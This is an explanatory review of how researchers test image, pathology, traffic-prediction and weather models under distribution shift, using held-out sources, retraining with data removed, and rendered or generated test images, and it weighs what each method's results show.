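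A program that searches for negative correlations will tend to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the pictures with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Randomly chosen pictures kept the strong positive correlation, and the pictures that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so the program was not just picking out mislabeled pictures. The X-ray result is less dramatic than it sounds, because if better models do worse on three quarters of the X-rays and still do better overall, their losses on that majority must be small next to their gains on the rest. The chosen X-rays also differed only modestly in medical content, with one category of lung-lining findings making up 68% of the chosen group and 61% of the full set.

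### Which test sets to collect

Deciding what to collect then becomes harder. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of the popular test sets are unsuitable for one of their main uses, judging methods meant to stop models from relying on spurious correlations. If ordinary and shifted accuracy rise together, the shift has probably not broken any correlation that matters, so removing a model's reliance on spurious correlations would not improve its shifted accuracy. This would explain why plain training so often matches or beats the specialised methods on these sets.

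The argument seems right for that purpose, but it should not be applied more widely. Somebody who wants to know how a classifier will do on next year's satellite pictures needs to test it on those pictures, whether or not the results fall on a line. A test set chosen because the line fails would exaggerate the risk from ordinary changes in the data. But a test set on which the line holds could mislead a hospital that fears its model has learned the stain instead of the tumour.

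The 2026 version of the paper recommends looking for natural interventions, which are events that change a familiar association for reasons unrelated to the model. Its example is a pandemic. Within weeks, a pandemic can change which patients a hospital X-rays and what a typical image from the ward looks like. Researchers can't create such an event for a test, so the useful data will mostly come from hospitals that were already keeping labelled records when it began.

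## Holding data back from training

A hospital group with labelled slides from five sites can create a distribution shift by training a model on four of the sites and testing it on the fifth. The fifth site is a *held-out domain*, a source of data that developers keep out of training and use only for testing. Its slides are out-of-distribution for that model only because the developers left them out, but they are still real slides labelled by pathologists. This is the easiest way to get a natural shift, and a program can do most of the work, since the slides and labels already exist and only the division into training and test data changes.

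Dividing the slides at random would again measure accuracy only on familiar hospitals.

### Hospitals and wildlife cameras

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten data sets with divisions of this kind, covering among other things satellite pictures, molecules, product reviews and computer code. They describe both the training and the test data as mixtures of sources:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

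Here $P_d$ is the distribution of data from source *d*, and $q_d$ is that source's share of the mixture. A source is held out if its share is zero in the training data and positive in the test data. Some of the ten data sets change the shares without reducing any to zero, and for those Koh and colleagues usually score a model on the group where it does worst.

The tumour data, Camelyon17-WILDS, come from 50 slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into about 450,000 small patches. The model predicts whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. They trained on three hospitals, used the fourth to choose settings, and tested on the fifth, which they picked because its patches looked the most different.

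The wildlife dataset, iWildCam2020-WILDS, contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which take pictures when something moves in front of them. The model assigns each photograph one of 182 labels, including "empty". Koh and colleagues divided these cameras at random.

| Task | Trained on | Held out for testing | Measure | Familiar sources | Held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in tissue patch | 3 hospitals | 1 hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
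| Animal in photograph | 243 cameras | 48 cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Animal in photograph | 243 cameras | 48 cameras | Accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% |

The two rows for animals come from the same models and the same pictures. The F1 score for a species combines the share of its animals that the model finds with the share of the model's answers for that species that are right. Macro F1 is the average over species, so an endangered cat seen in ten photographs counts as much as the ocellated turkey, which makes up 8% of the data. Accuracy fell by only four points because about a third of the pictures are empty and a few common animals fill many of the others. Judging by macro F1, performance seems to have fallen far more on the rare species, which are the ones ecologists mostly need.

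The 23-point drop on the tumour patches may not be due entirely to the change of hospital. The patches behind the 93.2% came from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so that figure overstates accuracy on new slides, and the fifth hospital's patches might also be harder for any model. Koh and colleagues checked the second possibility by moving one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and testing on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Training on a single slide from the hospital therefore recovered about half of the drop, so at least that much is due to the shift. Earlier work suggests that most of the difference between hospitals lies in the staining.

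Chance also plays a large part. Koh and colleagues trained the tumour model ten times, changing only the random numbers used in training. Accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, so two developers who followed identical instructions could easily end up with 64% and 77%. They could not have reliably identified the better model from results at the other four hospitals.

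WILDS was meant to help researchers find better training methods, and the first results were discouraging. On the tumour patches, three methods designed for shifts or for neglected groups scored between 59.5% and 68.4%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. On the camera-trap images, one of them improved macro F1 by 1.8 points over ordinary training, while the other two lowered it by at least seven. The methods clearly helped only on a data set of online comments, where the group with the worst results was already in the training data and the methods gave it more weight.

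A more recent improvement on hospital slides is probably mostly a gain in general accuracy. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built an image network whose internal features change in a fixed, known way when the image is rotated by 90 degrees. They trained it on PCam, another collection of tissue patches, and tested it on Camelyon17, where it beat an ordinary network by 2.25 points. It had also beaten the ordinary network by 1.85 points on PCam itself.

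### How many sources a test needs

The fifth hospital supplied 85,054 test patches, plenty for measuring accuracy at that hospital. Because they all come from one hospital, they provide only one data point for predicting accuracy at a sixth.

Suppose a developer tests one model on *n* held-out sources, and the next source is a random draw from the same pool. The model is equally likely to do worst on any of the *n* + 1 sources, so the chance that it does worse on the next one than on every source in the test is 1/(*n* + 1). For the 48 cameras that is about 2%. For the one hospital in Camelyon17-WILDS it would be 50%, however many patches were cut from the same ten slides. The true figure for that hospital test is probably lower, because Koh and colleagues deliberately picked an unusual-looking hospital, but nobody can calculate it because the choice wasn't random.

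In the same study, the models scored 84.9% at the other held-out hospital, the fourth, and 70.3% at the fifth. Some of that difference arose because the researchers stopped training when accuracy at the fourth was highest. Still, a developer who could test only on the fourth hospital would have judged the models much more favorably. Koh and colleagues warn that testing on a single new hospital may not be enough.

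### The shifts that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues included a data set only if it met three criteria. The shift had to cause a large drop in standard models' performance. People who work in the field had to consider the shift realistic. And the training data had to come from several labelled sources, so that a method could learn what varies between them.

Several plausible shifts failed the first criterion. BDD100K contains pictures from the cars of tens of thousands of drivers, and models had to identify which of nine kinds of object appear in each picture. Models trained on a mixture of day and night scored 87.1% on the same mixture and 89.7% on pictures taken outside daylight hours. In a test on different locations, accuracy fell from 87.9% to 86.9%. Koh and colleagues also found only modest losses for many shifts in product and restaurant reviews, such as a change of year or product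 category.

The driving result does not show that darkness is harmless to self-driving cars. Detecting that a picture contains a pedestrian is easier than locating the pedestrian, and earlier researchers had found that models that locate objects did lose accuracy on the same data.

A data set on police stops in New York was unsuitable as a test of distribution shift for a different reason. The task was to predict which people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon had one, and the models did much worse for some racial groups and places than for others. But the gap remained when Koh and colleagues trained models on only the groups with the worst results. They concluded that the gap came from noisier records for those groups, possibly because of biased policing, and not from distribution shift. If they had only compared accuracy between groups, the gap could have been mistaken for an effect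 of the shift.

These omissions are sensible for a collection meant to test remedies, since a method cannot fix a performance drop that does not occur. But they also mean that WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often natural shifts reduce performance. Averaging its ten drops would overestimate the drop from a typical shift, because the collection leaves out shifts that caused none.

### Re-dividing one collection of traffic scenes

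Pictures from hospitals and cameras come labelled with their source. Without such labels, a program can compute some property of each example and hold back one end of the range. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that predict where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will go in the next few seconds. A function *c* describes each scene, and a function *f* uses the description to decide whether the scene goes into training or is held out. Changing *c* gives a new test from the same recordings. All the scenes share one format and one set of sensors, so neither can explain a difference in results.

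They used about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds recorded traffic, and made three divisions, each with about 15% of the scenes held out:

- *Background road users.* People had marked which road users affect the self-driving car's decisions. Navarro and colleagues held out the scenes with the most irrelevant ones and then deleted those road users from the test versions, which should leave a good prediction unchanged.
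- *Safety relevance.* They gave each scene a score for how much danger the car has to anticipate, and held out the highest scores.
- *Road layout.* They turned each map into a network of connected lanes, grouped similar networks, and held out the groups that stood most apart.

The table gives the change from familiar to held-out scenes, averaged over five models. Each model makes six guesses for a path, and the path error is the distance between the true end point and the closest guess. A predicted path counts as a collision if it passes within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path.

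| Scenes held out | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random 15% | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Most background road users | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Highest safety relevance | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Most distinct road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

A developer who looked only at collisions would conclude that two of the three shifts made the models safer. The held-out road layouts turned out to be mostly long, straight corridors, where there is less to hit, even though the models judged distances along them worse. The fall in collisions in the first test may have a similar explanation, because deleting road users leaves fewer of them in the scene. (By the strict definition that test is a synthetic shift, since the researchers altered the scenes.)

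The safety result is weaker evidence of a shift than it appears in the table. Wayformer, the model with the smallest path errors there, ended 2.11 metres off on familiar scenes and 2.36 metres off on the dangerous ones. But when Navarro and colleagues divided the scenes at random, the same type of model was off by 2.31 metres on familiar scenes and 2.33 on new ones. Most of the gap therefore arose because the familiar scenes were easier once the dangerous ones had been removed. To measure the effect of the shift itself, a tester would need to run the model from the random division on the same dangerous scenes, much as Koh and colleagues did when they moved one slide. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per division, and the tumour results show how misleading a single run can be.

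### Why CLIP looked so robust

In all these tests, the researchers knew what the models had trained on. They did not know this about CLIP, which appeared in 2021 and seemed to have solved much of the problem.

CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and captions from the web. Training rewarded the model for matching each picture to its own caption rather than to the captions of other pictures, an objective called a contrastive loss. To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a kettle", and CLIP picks the class whose text best matches the picture. CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, half as many as most ImageNet classifiers, and also lost less on ObjectNet and on sketches and other renditions. Years of work on training techniques had not produced comparable improvements on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

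In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the captions, the wording of the class texts, and the contrastive loss. Earlier studies had already made the first unlikely by showing that more pictures of the same kind raise accuracy but not effective robustness.

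To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. A picture of a payphone, for example, was titled "A Phone Call at Night". They then trained one set of models on the captions and another on the class labels, using the same pictures. On most of the shifted tests, both sets fell along the same line, and both were far less robust than CLIP. Starting the caption models from the original CLIP's text encoder, which had been trained on all 400 million captions, raised their accuracy but not their effective robustness.

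CLIP models trained on the captioned photographs of YFCC show extra robustness. In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the pictures but removed most of the language. They first trained a network on about 15 million YFCC pictures without any text, then gave it class labels for 1.7 million of them, which a program had assigned by searching the captions for class names. This network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. The two models had about the same effective robustness.

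The last two candidates did no better. Networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. Among more than a hundred variations in the class texts, some did raise it, but only by making CLIP less accurate. Fang and colleagues got the same effect by mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses. (A random guesser loses nothing to a shift, so diluting a good classifier with guesses makes it look sturdier.)

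"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" attributes CLIP's robustness almost entirely to the variety of images in its training data. The captions matter only because they let developers collect varied images without paying people to label them.

One reason for caution is that the models in the caption experiment were poor classifiers, with ImageNet accuracies of about 16% to 51%, depending on the captions, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet reaches 77%. Captions might help in ways that only show up in stronger models, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause as an open question. A second reason is that CLIP's advantage shrinks when Shi and colleagues correct for differences in training data.

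### Removing pictures from the training data

If the range of training pictures explains CLIP's robustness, it could do so in two ways. A web collection might contain near-copies of the test pictures, in which case CLIP's results would be weak evidence of robustness. Or it might contain enough sketches, paintings and odd viewpoints for a model to learn what a sketched dog looks like in general. Researchers can't separate these explanations by comparing ready-made collections, but they can by removing pictures from one collection and retraining.

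*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tests the effect of having near-copies of test pictures in the training data. To make the web collection comparable to ImageNet in close matches, the researchers removed every training picture that was more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own training pictures are. The retrained models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models with the same ordinary accuracy.

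A second experiment, from *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed whole styles of picture from the training data. The researchers sorted web pictures into about 57 million natural photographs and about 16 million renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They trained CLIP models on photographs alone and compared them with models trained on equally large random samples of the unsorted collection, which they estimated was 8% to 14% renditions. The models trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions at every training set size. In another comparison, the researchers replaced a few million photographs with renditions while keeping the total the same, and performance on renditions improved greatly.

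A model apparently does not need to train on anything close to a given test picture, as long as it trains on plenty of pictures that differ from photographs in the same way. This would explain why removing pictures like the test pictures hardly mattered in the first experiment but mattered a great deal in the second. The first experiment removed particular sketches of dogs but left thousands of other sketches in place, while the second removed nearly all examples of how drawing changes an object's appearance.

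That fits well with Fang and colleagues' conclusion. The renditions in ImageNet-R, like the blur in ImageNet-C, are not unusual for a model trained on images from the web. CLIP's high score on ImageNet-R is therefore encouraging for anyone who wants to classify drawings, but it is weak evidence that CLIP would cope with a kind of picture that the web lacks. The style experiment is less relevant to ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, where CLIP also did unusually well, because they consist of ordinary photographs.

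### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasters can use the same design. They worry about how AI models, which learn from past weather, will handle the most destructive storm of the next decade, since it may be stronger than any on record in its region. Physically possible events that nobody has yet observed are called *gray swans*. Forecasters cannot test a model on one, but they can remove a known kind of storm from the training data and then test the model on storms of that kind.

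Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, held back training data from FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this step to forecast further. The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and covered 1979 to 2015. The lower the air pressure at a storm's centre, the stronger the storm. In these data, Category 3 storms start at roughly 988 hectopascals (hPa) and Category 5 storms lie below 970. Sun and colleagues made five training sets and tested the resulting models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

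| Left out of training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no Category 3–5 storms | About the same |
| All Category 3–5 storms in the tropics, also a quarter of the data | Strengthening stalls; pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Category 3–5 storms in the Western Pacific | Storms there strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |
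| Category 3–5 storms in the North Atlantic | Likewise for storms there |

The second row is a control. Without it, a critic could say the model in the third row failed because it had less data.

Sun and colleagues trained five models on each training set, starting from different random points, and ran every model from 51 slightly different versions of the initial weather. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, that gave 255 forecasts per training set. With the full data, nearly all the forecasts reached Category 5 strength, about a day late. Without strong storms in training, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, and none that Sun and colleagues describe came close to the real storm. When they started the forecasts from a storm already stronger than anything in training, the models predicted that it would weaken towards the range seen in training. An emergency planner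 relying on such a forecast would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign in the output that anything was wrong.

The weakness did not show up in ordinary tests. The models trained without strong storms forecast global weather, weaker storms and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well as the other models. A storm's track depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

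The training data always included low pressure, because storms outside the tropics often fall below 988 hPa, but those storms did not help the models forecast strong tropical cyclones. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from rising, condensing moist air, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Models trained without the Western Pacific examples still forecast 3 of 13 storms there about as well as models trained on the full data, even though location is implicit in the inputs and the models could have learned to associate strong storms with one ocean.

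This resembles the result with drawings. In both experiments, the models handled new cases when their training data included the same kind of case from other places or of other objects, and failed when it included none of that kind. Two experiments in such different fields are not enough to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a developer should check whether the training data includes the kinds of cases the model will face.

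Sun and colleagues also examined whether missing physics could explain why only some of the models failed. In real cyclones, the pressure pulling air inwards nearly balances the forces pushing it outwards. The forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre whether or not the training data included strong storms, so this missing physics does not explain the difference between the models.

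The test is harsher than reality in that it removed three categories of storm at once, while the next record storm may beat the last by only a few hPa. It also covers only one model and one kind of extreme weather, though Sun and colleagues predict that other AI weather models will share the weakness because they learn in much the same way. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the ones in operational use improved cyclone forecasts in several respects. Those models had trained on data that included strong storms, so their success does not show how well they would forecast such storms without having trained on any.

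### What nobody can hold back

Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it takes relatively little computation to train. One model still took about seven days on four high-end graphics processors, so the 25 models needed some 700 processor-days. They could not adjust a finished model instead, because it would already have learned from the storms they wanted to remove. They also had to remove the snapshots just before each strong storm, because the last stage of training uses two further time steps and the storms would otherwise have reappeared as prediction targets. For the largest language and image models, a single training run is so expensive that few developers would repeat it to test the effect of one gap in the training data, and outsiders cannot repeat it.

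The test result applies to the model that was retrained without the held-out data. The weather service will use a model trained on every storm it has, and the hospital group will probably put the fifth site's slides back before release, since more data usually helps. Nobody will have tested these final models on an unfamiliar source. The hospital group's developers have to assume that their final model would handle a sixth hospital about as well as the earlier model handled the fifth. The ten tumour models differed by many points despite being built in exactly the same way, so this assumption may be wrong even though it seems reasonable.

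The more basic limit is that developers can hold back only data they already have. Sun and colleagues could test a model on Category 5 storms left out of its training data because the record contains such storms. But no split of the record can test how a model trained on all of it would perform on a storm stronger than any recorded.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, try to get past this by generating the storm. Starting from a real hurricane, they use gradients, as an attack on a classifier does, to find small changes in the starting weather that make a weather model produce a worse storm. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. With small changes, the simulated storm turned west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They found similar storms starting from four other hurricanes. We can believe the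 atmosphere could produce these storms only as far as we trust the weather model on storms outside its training data, where FourCastNet failed.

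## Generated images and rendered scenes as tests

Researchers who test image classifiers also generate cases that nobody has collected. They have an advantage over storm forecasters, because anyone can look at a picture meant to show a kettle and tell whether it does. The pictures come either from a graphics engine, which renders a scene from three-dimensional models as a video game does, or from an image generator, which works from a written description.

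### Rendered scenes

A rendered image needs no labelling, because the program put the object in the scene. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) uses this to search for a classifier's failures. The tester supplies 3D models of objects, a set of environments, and a list of changes the classifier should withstand, such as a new rotation, distance or background. The program then renders combinations of these changes and records which ones make the classifier fail.

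In one case study, researchers rendered a coffee mug in 408 environments to test ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier. The classifier did best against skies, fields and mountains and worst indoors, where mugs usually are, apparently because indoor backgrounds are cluttered. It also did worse when the inside of the mug was visible, so the researchers filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee to test whether the contents affected its answer. Changing the drink changed the answer from about four in five viewpoints. One researcher went from the hypothesis to this result in less than a day.

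Rendering can also isolate the cause of an error better than photographs usually can. *PUG* (2023), from Meta, uses a commercial game engine to put the same 3D elephant on a road and in a museum. If a classifier recognises the elephant only on the road, the museum background caused the error. The ImageNet version of this test has 88,328 pictures of 151 classes and changes one factor at a time. The classifier that did best on most factors scored 83.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but 42.0% on rendered pictures when the background varied and 19.1% when the lighting varied. Accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on most newly collected test sets, but it did not significantly predict accuracy on the rendered pictures. Rendering may expose weaknesses that those test sets miss, or the classifiers may be failing because the pictures look rendered.

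Leclerc and colleagues checked for the second possibility by rebuilding their scenes in a real studio. For each object, they picked five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, arranged the real object to match, and photographed it. The classifier was right on both images or wrong on both 85% of the time. Since half the rendered scenes were failures, this figure would have been about 50% if results on the renderings were unrelated to results on the photographs. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill.

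So failures in rendered scenes can also occur in the real world, at least in one room and for objects that already had 3D models. But each class in the case studies had only one 3D model. The classifier recognised the rendered bowl 17.5% of the time on a plain white background, compared with 84% of ImageNet's bowls, and the gap may reflect that particular bowl more than bowls in general. The ImageNet version of *PUG* uses 724 bought or downloaded models, still fewer than five per class. The developer of the kettle app would need 3D models of kettles and kitchens before she could render any tests.

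### How ImageNet-D was made

An image generator removes the need for 3D models. A *diffusion model* learns from captioned pictures to turn random noise into an image, a little at a time, guided by a text prompt. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, used one called Stable Diffusion to build a test in four steps:

1. They paired 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, and turned each of the roughly 62,000 pairs into a prompt, such as "A backpack in the wheat field".
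2. The generator made pictures from the prompts. The object named in the prompt became the label.
3. They ran four classifiers on the pictures, three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50, and kept only the pictures that all four got wrong.
4. Graduate students and then paid online workers checked what was left. The workers said whether they could recognise the object, and whether somebody could use it as that object.

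The finished set has 4,835 pictures, of which 3,764 vary the background, for example by placing a bench in a swimming pool. To check the workers, Zhang and colleagues included a plainly correct picture, a plainly wrong one and two repeats in each batch, and discarded the answers of anyone who failed these checks. The 679 workers who passed reached 91% agreement on a sample.

The losses look very large. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, fell from 72.1% on ImageNet to 12.0%. The accuracy of LLaVA, an early vision-language model, fell from 79.3% to 49.7%, which is about chance, because LLaVA only had to choose between the right name and the wrong one that CLIP scored highest.

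### Selecting pictures that models fail on

Most of that loss comes from the third step. Before the selection, one of the four classifiers, a CLIP model, labelled 94% to 96% of the generated pictures correctly, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs, so the odd backgrounds and materials did not generally make the objects hard for it to recognise. Every picture in the finished set comes from the 4% to 6% that it mislabelled.

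Zhang and colleagues also ran the same selection on ordinary ImageNet photographs, keeping those that the four classifiers got wrong.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet photographs selected for failure | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

The selected photographs were harder than the generated pictures for all three models, although nobody had altered them. Zhang and colleagues offer this as evidence that failures on generated pictures carry over to new models much as failures on real ones do. It does support that, but it also means that the 60-point drop doesn't measure the effect of putting a bench in a swimming pool. ImageNet-D therefore has the same limitation as ImageNet-A.

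Selecting the pictures that a classifier gets wrong also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 generated pictures don't show the intended object, and that a classifier gets 4% of the other 980 wrong. That makes about 39 real failures and 20 false ones. A third of the apparent failures are then the generator's mistakes, although only 2% of the pictures are bad. If the classifier's error rate were 1%, the share would be two thirds. Dunn and colleagues found an effect of similar size with handwritten digits. They took an ordinary generator, not yet tuned to fool the classifier, and kept the digits that the classifier got wrong. Paid judges confirmed the intended label for only 66% of them.

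A tester who selects images that a model gets wrong has to check their labels by hand, and a larger share of those images will be junk as models improve.

### Searching the generator's inputs

Generating tens of thousands of pictures to keep a few thousand is wasteful. *SD-NAE* instead uses the classifier's gradient to look for failures, as an attack does. Stable Diffusion represents each word of a prompt as a list of numbers, and the search adjusts the numbers for the class word, such as "lion", to solve

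$$\min_{\hat e}\; -L\big(f(G(z,\hat e)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, R(\hat e, e)$$

Here $G(z, \hat e)$ is the picture the generator makes from noise *z* and the adjusted word $\hat e$, *f* is the classifier, and *L* is its loss on the label *y*. The term *R* penalises moving $\hat e$ far from the original word *e*, which is meant to keep the picture showing a lion.

The search started from pictures that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. In 43.5% of 200 runs, it found a picture that the classifier got wrong but that still showed the right object. Adjusting the noise instead worked only 10% of the time. The successful pictures differed from the originals in colour, background, viewing angle or pose, and nobody had listed those changes beforehand. This search comes closer than the other methods to an automatic search for natural shifts.

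People still did much of the work. The researchers began with 100 random classes, dropped those on which the classifier was already unreliable, and hand-picked ten of the remaining 25 because their objects were easy to judge. They then judged the results themselves. They concede that some pictures were "absurd and far from natural".

Raising the success rate may make the images less realistic. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024), which uses a later search of the same kind, reports fooling the classifier 79% of the time, and *VENOM* (2025) describes a trade-off between success and image quality in earlier diffusion-based attacks. In an earlier and extreme case, Dunn and colleagues tuned a large ImageNet generator to fool a classifier more than 99% of the time within 40 training steps, but a standard quality score typically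 fell from 70 to 12.

### Editing real photographs

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) starts from a real photograph, so most of the picture is already realistic. One program writes a caption, and a language model changes one part of it: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (from photograph to sculpture, for example). Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match. Automatic filters remove captions that alter the label and edited images that do not fit the new caption. In one example, huskies pulling a sled are changed to schnauzers, and a ResNet-50 no longer recognises the dog sled.

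The table gives accuracy on 15 ImageNet classes, which Prabhu and colleagues chose because classifiers are known to lean on the background for them.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Re-created by the generator, no edit | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Edited after a random change of word | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 50.1% |
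| Edited by LANCE | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

The program makes the edits without using the classifier, so selection has not inflated these losses. They range from about 4 to 8 points, compared with 60 for ImageNet-D.

Even these losses may be overestimates. Fifteen people looked at 50 of the edited pictures and found the original label still plausible for 95%. If 5% of the edited pictures had lost their object, and ResNet-50 had classified 80% of those correctly before the edits, the bad edits alone would account for 4 of the 5.8 points it lost. For ConvNeXt, they would account for the whole loss. Fifty pictures is a small sample, so the true share of bad edits could easily be 2% or 10%. A typical bad edit turned a typewriter into a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar". Prabhu and colleagues consider such cases too rare to matter much, which seems optimistic when the losses are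 this small.

### How often generated pictures are invalid

The share of bad pictures depends heavily on how far the generator has to go. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, measured this by generating ImageNet objects with shifts of adjustable strength. They trained small add-ons to Stable Diffusion, one for each combination of class and shift, and turned each up by degrees. If θ stands for the generator's weights, the shifted generator has weights

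$$\theta^* = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{\text{add-on}}$$

and raising *s* produces more snow, or a more cartoon-like picture. They generated snow and cartoon versions of 100 classes, started from pictures that clearly showed their object, and had students label the doubtful results. At the mildest setting, 0.4% of pictures no longer clearly showed the object. At the strongest, 29% did not.

They then built a filter from four similarity scores, which compare each picture with its prompt and with its unshifted version. On the hand-labelled pictures, the filter removed 88% of the invalid ones and 12% of the valid ones. People checked 300 pictures from the filtered benchmark and found three that did not show the intended object.

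Older test generators did far worse. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) examined three that software engineers had proposed for neural networks.

| Pictures | Who or what checked them | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Three older test generators, examined by Dola and colleagues | A generative model | 42% on average |
| Digits tuned to fool a classifier, from Dunn and colleagues | Paid judges | 20% |
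| Edited photographs, from Prabhu and colleagues | 15 people, 50 pictures | 5% |
| Strongest shifts before filtering, from Dünkel and colleagues | Students, with easy pictures passed automatically | 29% |
| Filtered benchmark, from Dünkel and colleagues | People, 300 pictures | 1% |

The first row uses a different definition of validity from the others. Dola and colleagues trained a generative model on the classifier's own training data and rejected any picture to which this model assigned a low probability. This is a sensible way to remove static, but it is unsuitable for testing natural robustness, because a model trained on shop photographs might well reject the kettle in the dim kitchen. An automatic check has to distinguish a strange picture of a kettle from a picture without one, which requires more information about kettles than the training set contains. The filter in *CNS-Bench*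 gets this information from models trained on much larger collections.

The label can also be unfair even when the image shows a valid object. Many classifiers fail abruptly once a picture becomes cartoon-like. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that some answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class, and a person might not call that answer a mistake.

### Whether classifiers react to the generator

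Generated pictures contain traces of the program that made them. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a ResNet-50 that identifies which generator made a picture with 98% accuracy under heavy noise, when trained on equally noisy pictures. The detectors in *GenSyn10* (2026) distinguish generated pictures from small real photographs more than 97% of the time, though all of them do worse on a generator they were not trained on. Any generated test therefore contains two shifts, the intended one and the change from photographs to generated pictures, and a classifier might be failing because of the second.

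Several results suggest that this second shift often does little harm. The unedited re-creations in *LANCE* barely lowered the classifiers' accuracy. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) repeats that check with a newer image editor, nano-banana, on about 1,000 pairs of pictures, and again finds negligible differences in vision-language models' scores. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes re-creations of 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears. A network could easily distinguish the copies from the originals, yet a classifier's error on generated pictures still roughly indicated its error on real ones.

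All three checks use copies of existing photographs, and a new scene or a heavy edit may stray further. On a standard measure of distance between collections of images, the re-creations in *LANCE* were 13.6 from the originals and the edited pictures were 55.4. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 further, either on about 111,000 generated pictures or on the same number of extra ImageNet photographs. The model trained on generated pictures scored 17 points higher than the other on ImageNet-D, but only 1.3 points higher on the real photographs in ObjectNet. Much of ImageNet-D's difficulty therefore seems to be specific to generated pictures.

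The result was better for drawings and other renditions. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on the generated images from *CNS-Bench* raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 27.3% to 37.6%. Eight of the benchmark's 14 shifts are artistic styles, and the gain suggests that generated sketches and paintings have a good deal in common with real ones.

### Generated snow and real snow

The most direct way to check a generated test is to compare a model's scores on generated and real images of the same shift. Dünkel and colleagues did this with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs of ten kinds of object, some of them taken in bad weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's ordinary photographs and tested it on real and generated images of bad weather.

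On the real photographs it scored 70% in snow, 66% in rain and 63% in fog. On the generated ones it stayed at around 95% up to medium strength and then declined, but remained above the real scores throughout. Fog lowered the score most in both sets, but there were only 24 real photographs of fog, so this agreement is weak evidence.

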